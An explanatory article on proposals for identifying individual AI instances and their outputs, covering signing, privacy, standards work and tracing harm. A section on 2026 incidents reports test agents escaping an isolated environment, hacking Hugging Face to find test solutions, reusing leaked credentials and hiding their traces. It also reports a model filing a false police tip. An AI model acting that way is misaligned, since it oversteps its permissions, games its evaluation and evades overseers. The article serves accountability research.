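# "IDs for AI Systems": the 2024 proposal to identify individual AI instances and their outputs

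## What an AI ID is and what it tells people

An AI ID is a proposed record that identifies one running copy of an AI system and gives people information about it. The copy might be a single chat session with ChatGPT, or a single agent (an AI system that acts with little supervision) that someone has sent to book a flight. Chan, Kolt and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the universities of Toronto, Oxford and Cambridge, set out the proposal in *IDs for AI Systems* in June 2024. The idea grew out of shorter discussions in OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit and colleagues, 2023) and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

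A person can know they are dealing with an AI system without knowing which one it is, who runs it, or whom to contact when it goes wrong. Since 2 August 2026, providers of chatbots and virtual assistants in the EU have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin. Chan and colleagues pointed out before the rule took effect that someone who gets this notice may not learn which system it is. That person may not know, for instance, that the system is unusually easy to hijack, and so have no reason to take extra care.

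Website operators often have less information than that. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, mostly from public material. For 21 of them, they found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Seven published stable network addresses and user-agent strings (short text that identifies a browser or program to a website), so that a site could check where a request came from. Six used strings that look like the Chrome browser's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, and the signature confirms only that a request came from that product, which has many users.

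The proposal draws on existing identifiers from both inside and outside computing. An aircraft's tail number leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. It can also lead to facts about every Boeing 747, but an airline deciding whether to fly a particular 747 wants to know about that one. A serial number lets a manufacturer recall a faulty product or a court attach liability for it. A website's certificate lets a browser check that the site belongs to the domain in the address bar. Each of these identifiers belongs to one particular thing, and information about the whole type comes with it.

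### Systems, instances and the handles that already exist

Chan and colleagues define a system as a model together with the software that runs it, such as ChatGPT with a particular version of GPT-4. A deployer is an organisation that runs systems for users, whether or not it developed them. An instance is one use of a system, identified by the user who started it and the history of interaction since. Two people chatting with the same version of ChatGPT are using two instances of one system.

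The boundary is drawn there because what happens earlier in a session can affect what the instance does next, while what happens in a stranger's session normally does not, unless the two instances exchange messages or act on the same thing, such as a shared bank account. Instances of the same system can behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions, an attacker took one over, or one malfunctioned. Facts about the system, by contrast, have to hold whatever its users type. Copying, merging and further training blur the boundary between instances, but for most purposes an instance can be treated as one chat session.

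An AI ID contains an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance. It can be random, or it can encode information such as when the instance started. The attributes are any other information that might be relevant to the instance. The ID can include them directly (the deployer's name) or link to them (a database of past incidents).

Services already have several ways to tell visitors apart, but none reliably identifies an individual AI instance. An API token, a secret string that gives a program access to a service, belongs to a user or a device and works with only one service, so an airline and a hotel cannot tell from their tokens that the same agent visited both. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, make the same point about OAuth tokens, which let a program act on someone's account without the password, and add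 that such tokens cannot connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. User accounts distinguish between customers, but not between the agents that one customer runs. IP addresses change, and several people can share one. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a system's testing and limits, covers the system as a whole, not individual instances. A program could put "ChatGPT" in its request, but an attacker's program could do the same, so the service could not rely on the name.

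### What goes into an ID

Chan and colleagues sort attributes into four kinds, but do not claim that the list is complete. Behaviour covers past events, chiefly incidents. Properties are the contents of a system card or the results of tests. Context covers the instance's instructions and any external memory it draws on, either of which might contain a jailbreak (text written to make a model drop its safeguards). Relationships are links to the instances that created this one and the instances it created. If a user tells an instance to run an influence campaign, and it creates a separate instance for each target, those links let an investigator trace the campaign back to the original instance.

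Any of these can be narrow or broad. For example, an ID could link to incidents involving only this instance, any instance with harmful instructions in its prompt, or any instance of the same user. It could also link to incidents between hospitals and the version of GPT-4 dated 9 April 2024, all incidents with that version, or all incidents with any version of GPT-4. Narrower records are more informative when they exist, but they will usually be empty for a chat session ten minutes old. Chan and colleagues expect instance-level incident records to matter more for agents that run for a long time.

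The table applies this to an invented case in which a traveller's agent is planning a trip and has created a second agent to book the flight and hotel. The fields describe the second agent.

| Field | Example of its contents | Kind | Instance-specific or shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique string | (the identifier itself) | Instance-specific |
| Deployer | Name and contact address of the company running the agent | Property | Shared by all instances that the company runs |
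| System card | Test results, known weaknesses | Property | Shared by all instances of the system |
| System incidents | Link to reports of double bookings by this system | Behaviour | Shared by all instances of the system |
| Instance incidents | A hotel site's complaint this morning about malformed requests | Behaviour | Instance-specific |
| Instruction check | Result of a scan for jailbreaks in the prompt and memory | Context | Instance-specific |
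| Ancestor | ID of the planning agent | Relationship | Instance-specific |
| User | The traveller's verified name, if the ID includes it at all | Context | Shared by all of the traveller's instances |

For a first trial, Chan and colleagues suggest much less: a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and the links to ancestors and descendants. The first two would fit just as well on a label for the whole system, so the case for identifying individual instances in this minimal version depends on the identifier and the links. Chan and colleagues present the links as a simple way to test whether instance-level identification is useful.

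### Who sees it, and for how long

The airline would receive the ID with the booking request. It is therefore a primary party, as are the traveller and any other AI instance the agent deals with. Secondary parties, such as auditors and regulators, get the ID from a primary party or from records. Some will be parties the deployer didn't expect. For example, a data breach could expose IDs to the public, or a legal investigation could expose them to a government.

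Under selective disclosure, different parties can see different fields of the ID. The airline could learn that the scan found no jailbreak without reading the agent's instructions, which may mention the traveller's health or budget. If the ID includes a verified name, perhaps only a government authority should be able to open that field. However, Chan and colleagues concede that anyone who obtains the name can pass it on.

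*Visibility into AI Agents* had already proposed two ways of grading access to this sort of record. Access could vary in detail, so that a regulator might get summary statistics, records without names, or records with names. It could also vary in volume, covering everything, whatever matches an approved search, or specific records requested for a compelling reason. The paper favors the minimum that serves a legitimate purpose, but notes that harm may surface after an agent has stopped running, so logs may have to be kept long afterward. *IDs for AI Systems* leaves the retention period open, to vary with storage and the field of use, much as banks must keep certain records for set periods.

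People may also see an ID and ignore it, as internet users often ignore signs that a site is untrustworthy. Or they may misread it, since even specialists struggle to say what a test result implies outside the test. Software could decide for them, as browsers do when they reject invalid certificates. But browsers only have to check whether a certificate is valid, and nobody has yet worked out what information would justify rejecting an AI system. The ID's contents may also be out of date. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the system card, and they suggest regular audits.

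### Privacy, tracking and exclusion

An identifier by itself reveals nothing about the user, but the timestamps and activity details linked to it, such as those in an incident report, could be enough for an outsider to work out who the user is. For example, few users are likely to have booked both a 6.40 flight to Lisbon and a hotel beside a particular clinic. Services that find that abuse correlates with certain patterns of activity would then have a motive to collect more of this data. Chan and colleagues propose selective disclosure and limits on what goes into an ID, but they offer no test of how much is too much.

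The deployer may also keep a database that connects IDs to user accounts, which attackers could steal or an overreaching government could demand. The 2024 paper names both dangers but has no specific remedies for them. Later designs include some. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop of 25 specialists that August, propose that a third-party registry hold the link between an agent and the person responsible for it. A neutral party would hold sensitive data in escrow until it is released through due process of law.

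China has built a similar system at national scale. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Ministry of Public Security knows who a person is but not which agents are theirs, while the State Information Center knows which agents belong to which pseudonym but not who is behind it. Businesses see neither set of records. Several of the authors work for bodies involved in the system, and the paper predates its launch, which was due in the third quarter of 2026, so it reports no results from use. The authors acknowledge that a state that compels both agencies can identify anyone. The split therefore makes a stolen database much less useful to a thief but does far less to prevent government overreach.

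Tracking across services is harder to prevent by design, because an AI ID is partly meant to let people recognise the same agent in different places. Companies could record the IDs they encounter, as advertisers do with cookies, and the records for a long-lived personal assistant would reveal much about its user's preferences. Advertisers or political campaigns could then try to influence the assistant through the text it reads. Chan and colleagues say only that this needs further study. The scheme of Hadfield and colleagues uses pairwise pseudonymous identifiers; in identity systems, "pairwise" normally means that each counterparty sees a different string. That would make tracking harder, but an airline and a hotel with complaints about the same agent would have to go through the registry to match them.

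IDs that include information about users would also allow services to rank them. If a trait correlates with fraud, a service may turn away people who have the trait but have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues add that the ranking could be unjust even where the trait does cause the fraud, but they offer no solution. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Private Again* that an agent that shops without revealing its user deprives a retailer of the data it would need to discriminate, provided that nothing connects one session to the next. A lasting ID shown to many shops would create that connection. But they also argue that under full anonymity, a customer who does suffer discrimination can no longer prove it, since no record shows who received which treatment.

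*IDs for AI Systems* says little about attackers who target particular agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes the threat in more detail. Leaked activity logs could show which agents are worth attacking and which websites they visit, and an attacker could plant malicious instructions on those sites to extract data or trigger a transfer of money. It lists how to design IDs that resist such attacks as an open research question.

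The last worry is that people may have to use IDs they don't want. If agents with IDs come to deal only with one another, agents without them lose out, and users may have to accept all the risks above to take part. *IDs for AI Systems* does propose a policy on this. It says a universal requirement may not be warranted, recommends limited experiments where the stakes are high (large payments, contacting people), and wants services to stay open to instances without IDs, perhaps with a cap on their requests. Services might not stay open once large companies preferred agents with IDs, and the paper calls the consequences unclear. A year later, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* recommended research on dedicated channels for agent traffic, partly because such channels would make IDs easier to require.

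### Agent IDs, identity binding and certification

Much of the dispute over privacy concerns one field, the user's identity. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues made it central to their proposed identifier, which resembled a business registration and contained information on the user. They wanted the identifier to be optional, with anonymity in many circumstances. *IDs for AI Systems* made the user's identity one of many possible attributes, perhaps suitable where an agent has access to critical infrastructure. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* moved it to a separate mechanism.

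The 2025 paper calls that mechanism identity binding. Someone authenticates a legal person, human or corporate, and then links that person to an agent or to its actions, as a registry links a car to a driver. The link need not be public; it could show a counterparty only that some real person is linked to the agent. Certification means making, checking and revoking claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without approval, or whether it deletes confidential data after use. The agent ID, which is the 2024 AI ID applied to agents, only identifies the instance and presents any certificates and bound identities it has, and at minimum it contains just an identifier.

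Each part of an ID can fail while the others work. An ID may correctly identify an agent whose certificate is worthless. "IDs for AI Systems" cites TRUSTe, later TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often did not carry out the checks it claimed to. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without. Identity binding also reduces anonymity, which can expose people to harassment and deter whistleblowers.

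He and his colleagues would still put identity binding first. In their view, an injured party has a remedy only if the action can be reliably traced to a definite legal person, and even perfect monitoring of an anonymous agent does not identify a defendant. If they are right, an ID with no person bound to it can help a bank decide whether to deal with an agent and help a deployer find and stop it, but a defrauded customer would have nobody to sue unless the deployer is liable or can name the user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* leaves open when an ID should link to information that identifies the user.

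## How an ID is issued, attached and checked

A company that runs a chatbot or agent can create an ID for each instance and attach it to what the instance sends, because the company can usually see when a session begins. Chan and colleagues suggest an identifier in two parts, `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of a system share the first part, and the second belongs to one instance. If the traveller's planning agent runs on a system called `tripbot-4`, its identifier might be `tripbot-4:8c1e`. The deployer should change the system identifier whenever it changes the underlying model, so ChatGPT would have different system identifiers when running on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

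### When an instance gets a new ID

Pressing "new chat" creates a new instance, and the deployer generates a new identifier for it. The rule is less obvious when users reopen, copy or combine sessions. The table gives the rule Chan and colleagues propose for each case, using invented identifiers as examples.

| What the user does | What the deployer does | Resulting identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a new chat | Creates a new instance identifier | `tripbot-4:8c1e` |
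| Reloads a saved chat | Keeps the old ID, or creates a new one that links to it | `tripbot-4:8c1e` |
| Regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | Gives each branch its own ID, with a link to the original | `tripbot-4:a90b` and `tripbot-4:d377` |
| Merges two instances | Creates a new ID that can link to both; the originals keep theirs | `tripbot-4:f015` |
| Fine-tunes the system (trains it further on new data) | Creates a new system identifier that links to the old one | `tripbot-4-custom:02be` |

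A reloaded chat keeps its ID because its history still affects what it does. A malicious instruction that the agent read on Monday is still in its history when the user reopens the chat on Thursday. Chan and colleagues propose this rule only tentatively, and a new ID linked to the old one would give access to the same information.

Regeneration works differently because it can split one conversation into two. Suppose an instance gives answer *a* at time *t*, and the user asks for another and gets *b*. The user can then carry on from each, which produces two conversations that share a history only up to *t*. These are separate instances, so a complaint that one branch double-booked a hotel shouldn't appear on the other's record. But anything that went wrong before *t* is relevant to both, and the ancestor link lets people find it. The same reasoning applies when someone copies a session for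 another user.

Chan and colleagues illustrate merging with software that makes two users' instances debate each other and returns the result to both users. The combined instance can draw on what both instances have read, so a weakness in either could affect it. The original instances keep their own IDs because they can keep running separately.

Fine-tuning can change a system's behaviour, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Other people could judge the new system better if they knew what data it was fine-tuned on. But users may expect that data to stay private, and some deployers inspect it only to detect abuse and comply with the law.

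The paper leaves open how far someone should follow the links. Information from a descendant can matter to people who dealt with its ancestor. For example, if a copy of a session malfunctions on Friday, someone who relied on the original on Thursday may want to know.

These rules all depend on the deployer noticing what has happened. If a user opens a new chat and pastes in an entire old conversation, the deployer sees a new session with a long first message and creates an ID with no ancestor. A user can also write a program that sends a question to two deployers' instances and combines the answers, without either deployer knowing that the combined system exists. A missing ancestor link is therefore weak evidence that an instance has no ancestor. Deployers could look for similar inputs across a user's sessions, but this is more invasive, and Chan and colleagues think it may be appropriate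 only in high-stakes fields.

### What makes an ID trustworthy

Suppose an airline receives an ID along with a booking request. Chan and colleagues list four conditions that have to hold before the airline can trust it:

1. The ID is the same one that its author created.
2. The author is who the ID claims it is.
3. The ID belongs to the instance that made the request.
4. The airline trusts the author.

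An attacker could try to defeat the checks in three ways. In tampering, the attacker changes a genuine ID on its way to the airline, perhaps by removing a link to past incidents. In ID spoofing, the attacker writes a new ID and claims that a well-known deployer issued it. In instance spoofing, the attacker uses a genuine ID for a different agent.

TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, stops outsiders from changing an ID in transit. To guard against ID spoofing, the deployer digitally signs the ID with a secret key, and the airline checks the signature with the matching public key, which a certificate authority or another trusted party has confirmed belongs to the deployer. But neither measure prevents instance spoofing, because an exact copy of a signed ID still has a valid signature. To stop an attacker from reusing the ID, the deployer also has to tie it to the specific output it came with.

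Chan and colleagues call an ID system verifiable if it defends against all three attacks, but a verifiable ID can still be wrong. If a deployer signs an ID that links to an outdated system card, the signature proves that the deployer attached the link, but not that the card describes the current model. A dishonest deployer can also sign invented test results with a valid key. Because they set aside the accuracy of attributes and the trustworthiness of whoever wrote them, the airline would need some other reason to believe what the ID contains, such as an independent audit.

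### Signing the output

The version of the paper that Chan and colleagues published in June 2024 described how a deployer could tie an ID to an output. The deployer computes a hash of the output, which is a short code that changes if anyone changes the text. It then signs the ID and the hash together:

`signature = Sign(deployer's secret key, ID + hash(output))`

The airline receives the output, the ID and the signature. It hashes the output and uses the deployer's public key to check that the signature matches both the hash and the ID. If an attacker attaches the signed ID to a different output, the hash is different and the check fails.

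This works only if the deployer signs the right thing. The June version illustrates the point with a request in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange structured data. A booking might look like this:

`{"flight": "Lisbon 06:40", "seats": 1}`

A language model writes such a request piece by piece, ending with the closing brace. If the deployer signed only that last piece, the signature would cover just the ID and the hash of `}`, which is the same for every JSON request of this kind. An attacker could then change the booking to 40 seats, keep the signature, and pass the check. The deployer therefore has to sign the whole request, including the flight and the number of seats.

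Any later edit, even a harmless one, also breaks the signature. A user who corrects a spelling mistake in a signed email changes the hash, and so does a program that adds a space to a JSON request. The recipient learns only that the text differs from what the deployer signed, and can't tell a harmless correction from an attack. This is a problem for agents because the user's own software often turns the model's output into the request that a website receives, so if the deployer signs the raw output, the website never sees the text that was signed.

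A valid signature doesn't stop someone from sending the same signed request twice. The airline would need another way to recognise a repeat, such as an expiry time or a number it accepts only once.

The third version, from October 2024, leaves out this design and refers to existing technology instead. To address instance spoofing, it suggests C2PA, a standard for attaching signed claims to a file. C2PA also ties the claims to particular content, so the basic idea remains. But the October version no longer specifies which parts of a request deployers should sign, or mentions that a harmless edit can make a genuine ID fail.

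### People who run their own models

Someone who runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on their own computer has no deployer to issue an ID. For this case, the June version sketched a design in which the software running the model obtains signatures from a certificate authority. It also discussed the risk that the authority could be compromised. An attacker with its signing key could produce valid signatures for false IDs, and services that relied on the authority would accept them.

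The October version drops this design too, and leaves self-run systems to future work. Chan and colleagues mention Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that automated the issuing of website certificates, as a possible model. A similar service could work with software such as Transformers, a library for running models, or AutoGen, a framework for building systems out of several agents. But the paper no longer explains how the software and the authority would divide the work. Losing this design matters more than losing the other, because no existing standard fills the gap as C2PA does for outputs. Chan and colleagues point out that if services start to require IDs, people without a simple way to get one will be locked out or have to use a deployer.

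The comparison with websites is also limited. A certificate authority can check from the outside that an applicant controls a domain, but it can't easily check which model is running on someone's laptop, and the owner can alter the software that reports it.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design with no central registrar. An agent's identifier comes from its public key, so whoever holds the secret key can prove that they control the identifier. The authors argue that a central registrar suits agents poorly because agents can be copied and retired at machine speed, across platforms that don't trust each other. The design adds a hash of the model, a profile of its normal behaviour, and a time-limited authorisation from a human responsible for the agent.

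The behaviour profile is meant to catch an owner who registers one model and then secretly runs another. A hash in an ID can't reveal this by itself, since the owner could keep presenting the old hash. Ramil and colleagues compare the agent's behaviour with its profile while it runs, and prove that their check detects tampering under stated assumptions. In practice, a malicious model that behaved normally on everything the check measured would go undetected until it did something unusual. The design doesn't use trusted hardware, which could give more direct evidence of what is running, because the authors want it to work on as many machines as possible.

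### Who does what

An AI system may reach users through several companies. For example, Chan and colleagues describe a deployer that sells access to its system to a second company, which builds its own system on it for users. The second company should link to the first deployer's ID or include the same information in its own. If it rewrites the output, the first deployer's signature no longer matches, so the second company would have to sign the new version.

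Service providers have to pass IDs on as well. A bank that makes a payment for an agent should show the ID to the recipient. If an agent posts on social media, the ID may not fit in the post, so the platform would need to store it as metadata and let readers open it through an icon.

The table combines these tasks with others that arise once agents run for weeks and their models change.

| Party | Tasks |
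|---|---|
| Model developer | Supplies information about the model's origin and abilities, and announces changes that make older information unreliable |
| Deployer | Creates identifiers, links ancestors and descendants, signs IDs and keeps their contents up to date |
| Company building on another's system | Links to the supplier's ID or includes its information |
| Software framework | Requests and attaches IDs for people who run their own models |
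| Certificate authority | Confirms who owns a public key; in the June 2024 design for self-run systems, also supplies signatures |
| Cloud platform | Ties an agent's credentials to the environment where it runs |
| Service provider | Checks the ID, decides whether to deal with the instance and shows the ID to people it affects |

The cloud platform is responsible for a further defence against instance spoofing. Google Cloud, for example, gives each agent on its Vertex AI Agent Engine an identity that works only in a trusted environment, so stolen credentials don't work elsewhere. Deployers also have to decide what happens to an agent's credentials if it keeps running after the session in which a user authorised it. The credentials could expire, pass to someone else or require fresh approval.

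### A registry instead of a signed label

In the workshop design that Hadfield and colleagues reported, a third-party registry does much of this work. To get a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, an agent has to register there and name its principal, the person or company responsible for it.

The registry also holds an agent profile. The standard profile would list the models and other components behind the agent, along with their evaluations; identify the principal; and state what the agent is allowed to do and who approved it. Other fields would depend on the use, and might include the agent's goals. A counterparty can ignore all this, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile. A newspaper website might only confirm the identifier, while a bank might want proof that the agent may transfer a large sum.

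In the 2024 proposal, the attributes or links to them are sent with the request. With a registry, the counterparty looks them up, which makes records easier to correct but means checks depend on the registry being available. The registry also records a responsible person from the start, which *IDs for AI Systems* treats as optional.

Hadfield and colleagues want a protocol to track an agent's ancestry and authorisations whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but they give no rule for whether a copied agent keeps its identifier. The 2024 rules are more useful on this point. Hadfield and colleagues also don't explain how an agent would prove that an identifier is its own, although they expect existing standards for verifiable claims to support their design. Without such proof, someone could copy the identifier much as a thief copies a licence plate.

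### Where standards stand

None of the main standards efforts has yet produced an adopted standard for identifying single chat sessions. The most concrete work is on signed web requests, for which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has a working group called Web Bot Auth. On 1 September 2026 the group published *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) as an Internet-Draft, a proposal that lapses after six months unless someone updates it.

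Under the draft, an agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request and includes that address. A website fetches the keys, checks the signature and can then log, limit or block the address, as it might do with an IP address today. The address is the identifier, so the operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation.

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at that address signed the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can move to a new address. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this, since it is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. It also gives websites no way to share their opinions of an agent, so a common record of incidents would need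 a separate system.

The draft requires the agent to sign at least the name of the website or the full address of the page it is requesting. That prevents someone from sending the request to a different site. But as in the JSON example, an attacker who intercepts the request could change its contents unless the signature also covers them. Expiry times limit how long anyone can reuse a signed request.

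In most cases, such a signature would identify a company or one of its products. The address usually names a whole domain, which all of a company's agents can share. An operator could publish a separate address for each agent, but a website couldn't tell from the signature alone whether an address stood for one session or a product with a million users.

Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, proposed giving each agent a permanent identifier, tied where possible to a security chip or similar device whose key nobody can copy. One device could support only one identity in a given part of the registry, so someone who wanted a thousand fake identities there would need a thousand devices. Agents without such hardware could register at a lower level of trust, so self-run systems could still take part.

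This identifies a lasting agent, whose reputation would follow it forever. That suits a delivery robot better than a chat session, because one server can run thousands of sessions, and many systems now create agents for a single task and delete them minutes later. Drake's proposal was an individual Internet-Draft from April 2026, without the working-group status of the Web Bot Auth draft, and it was due to expire on 16 October 2026.

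The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked for views on a possible demonstration of how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a conference session on the agency's next steps. A NIST post based on those responses argues that many problems with agents' credentials are decades old, and that developers should build on established identity standards.

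By November, NIST had posted a summary of the comments on the project's web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, but was still asking for feedback on the project's scope and on whether a demonstration was the right approach. NIST has therefore not settled whether an identifier should refer to an instance, a product or a company.

China's national technical committee for information technology standards, TC28, has begun work on standards called *Agent Identity Code* and *Agent Identity Management*. They are meant to include identifiers for both agent packages and individual instances, along with rules for registering them and issuing credentials.

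## Using IDs to trace harm to those responsible

An investigator can usually trace an AI ID to a deployer, then use the deployer's records to find the user. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which someone runs telephone scams with an AI agent.

### From a scam call to a user

1. A user tells an agent to carry out scam calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps with different deployers, and has each one make calls.
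2. Each sub-agent connects to a telephone service and presents its ID, which names its deployer and links to the original agent's ID.
3. The telephone company puts the call through and stores the ID in its call detail record, the log entry it keeps for that call.
4. Some victims complain to the telephone company, which notifies the police.
5. The police look up the records for those calls and contact the deployers named in the IDs. They may need a warrant to see the deployers' logs.
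6. The ancestor links lead from the sub-agents to the original agent, whose deployer can look up the account that started it.

The ID doesn't need to contain the scammer's name. The telephone company learns which deployers are involved, and the account details stay with the deployers until the police have grounds to ask for them. But if the scammer opened the account with a false name and a stolen card, the police will have to continue the investigation by ordinary means.

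The links help most when the calls come from many sub-agents at several companies, because they show that forty complaints belong to one case. But links between companies are also easy to lose, because a deployer learns about an ancestor at another company only if the first agent's software passes the ID along, and a scammer who writes that software has a strong incentive to leave it out.

Without IDs, the police could still ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' IP addresses if the telephone company had recorded them, but this would take extra time and possibly another warrant. Chan and colleagues write that, on a conservative view, IDs would save time here but might not enable anything that was impossible before.

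Saving time could still matter a great deal. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, argue that existing methods are good enough for any single incident, but that each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them. They compare this with NIST's catalogue of software vulnerabilities, where the backlog grew in 2025 even though NIST processed nearly 42,000 entries, 45% more than in any earlier year. The comparison is loose, since cataloguing a software flaw is a much smaller job than finding a criminal.

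A scammer can also avoid IDs altogether, by choosing a deployer that doesn't issue them or by running a model at home. Chan and colleagues suggest that the telephone company could refuse to connect agents without an ID, but that works only if the company can tell that a customer is an AI agent.

### A malfunctioning agent and a certified one

In another scenario in the paper, a user's agent causes harm unintentionally. It is collecting recommendations from many websites when it malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading services. Each service blocks the agent and uses its ID to notify the deployer. The deployer receives several complaints about the same ID, investigates, and may shut the agent down.

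Without IDs, each service could revoke the agent's API token or block its IP address, but the agent could keep operating on services it hadn't used before. The services could instead warn the user, which might be enough if the user is paying attention. Chan and colleagues see the ID as a backup for cases where users run many agents and rarely check them. They concede that the deployer may not respond, and that nobody knows how much damage such agents would do.

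The remaining scenario concerns preventing harm: a user wants to know that no attacker has planted instructions in a stranger's agent before sharing sensitive information with it. A trusted third party scans the agent's history and adds a certificate to its ID. The third party could send the certificate straight to the user, but the user would still need an identifier to know which agent it describes. Scanning the agent's whole history is also seriously intrusive, so Chan and colleagues suggest testing its behaviour instead. Either check can go out of date quickly, because the agent may read a malicious page a minute later.

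### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models in what was meant to be an isolated environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet through a flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test problems, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of its production systems.

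Hugging Face detected the attack and could see that an autonomous agent system was behind it. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had reported the attack to the police but still didn't know which model the attacker had used, or even whether it was a hosted model or one that anybody could download. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data.

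An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate strange activity in its own research systems, with no sign yet of a connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the outside account and the hostname of OpenAI's package service. The two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident.

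If the agents' requests had carried valid IDs, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI several days earlier, as soon as it noticed the attack. But the requests probably wouldn't have carried them. The agents logged in with credentials that real Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and sent some of their traffic through other companies' services. OpenAI could have attached IDs at the approved exit from its test environment, but the agents found a different way out. Independent researchers also report, in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, that the agents tried to remove traces of their work.

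IDs might have been more useful inside OpenAI. Until early July, many of its research agents shared one credential for the package service. That credential by itself couldn't show which agent had done what, but instance identifiers would have distinguished them. Ancestor links would have helped less. They record only that one agent created another, but agents in separate test runs had found each other's notes in the package service and begun to share credentials and techniques there.

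Knowing which agents are responsible doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop them. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of hacking test and saw agents using the package service to exchange messages. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its own security tests. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three other organisations. In these cases too, the developer used its own records to trace the access to its models.

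### The false tip in Philadelphia

Also in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune covered the case in October in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

This is a better case for IDs than the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic was running the model itself, in its evaluations or internal work, and had no reason to hide that. Its software could have attached an ID to every request the model sent, even if the model didn't identify itself. Anyone at the police department who opened the tip could then have seen that it came from an AI system and whom to contact.

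But the police site would have needed software to read the ID and show it next to the tip. Someone would also have had to look at a message in the spam pile and report it to Anthropic. A simple rule to notify the deployer automatically whenever a site rejects an agent's message might have shortened the two months more than the ID alone.

### Who could make agents show IDs

A scammer gains nothing by showing an ID, and even an honest user may not want the trouble. Chan and colleagues therefore consider who could insist on IDs. Governments could require certain businesses to ask for them. Governments already make banks check who is behind some transactions, and could extend this requirement to large payments by AI agents.

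Service providers could act without a law. Besides capping requests from agents without IDs, they could let agents with IDs skip CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep programs out. Large companies could avoid dealing with agents that have no ID. Software that checks IDs for its users could do the same.

Chan and colleagues would require IDs only for high-stakes uses, because IDs bring costs and privacy risks in every use, while their benefits depend on what the agent can do. A bank could use an ID to turn away an agent that is likely to make mistaken payments, and to investigate if money goes missing. Telephone services, messaging platforms and sites where people do small paid tasks are also high-stakes, because an agent that can contact people may persuade them to do things it can't do itself.

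Some of the proposed pressure to use IDs depended on the fact that agents in 2024 struggled to use ordinary web pages. They worked better through plugins, software that connects an AI system directly to a service, and a plugin could require an ID before doing anything. Because someone could write a plugin without this check, Chan and colleagues suggested restricting the service itself as well.

Agents now need plugins much less. In October 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 described even this small, fast model as "particularly effective" at using computers. An agent that can fill in a web form can use the same page as a human customer, without going through the plugin's ID check.

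CAPTCHAs were supposed to catch agents that did this. Chan and colleagues expected CAPTCHAs to fail eventually and called them an interim measure to use until people had a reliable way to prove they are human without revealing who they are. According to Swarm traces, the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to build CAPTCHA solvers to open accounts.

A limit on requests is more robust because the service doesn't have to know who is human. It can apply the same limit to everyone without an ID, and most people will never reach it. But almost no limit would stop a single large payment or convincing phone call. In those cases, a bank or telephone company would have to rely on what it knows about the account holder, and make that person responsible for declaring any agent that uses the account.

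### Cheap, borrowed and forged IDs

Every new chat gets a new ID, so someone whose agent is blocked can start another in seconds. Blocking only the instance ID therefore does very little to stop a determined abuser.

The service can report the ID to the deployer, which can identify the user's account and close it. Opening a new account takes more effort than starting a new chat, especially if the deployer asks for a payment card. If the ID links to incidents across all of a user's instances, starting a new chat doesn't clear the user's record. If the deployer ignores complaints, the service can restrict all of that deployer's agents, though this also restricts its honest customers. For an agent that malfunctions by accident, blocking the instance may be enough, since nobody is trying to get around the block.

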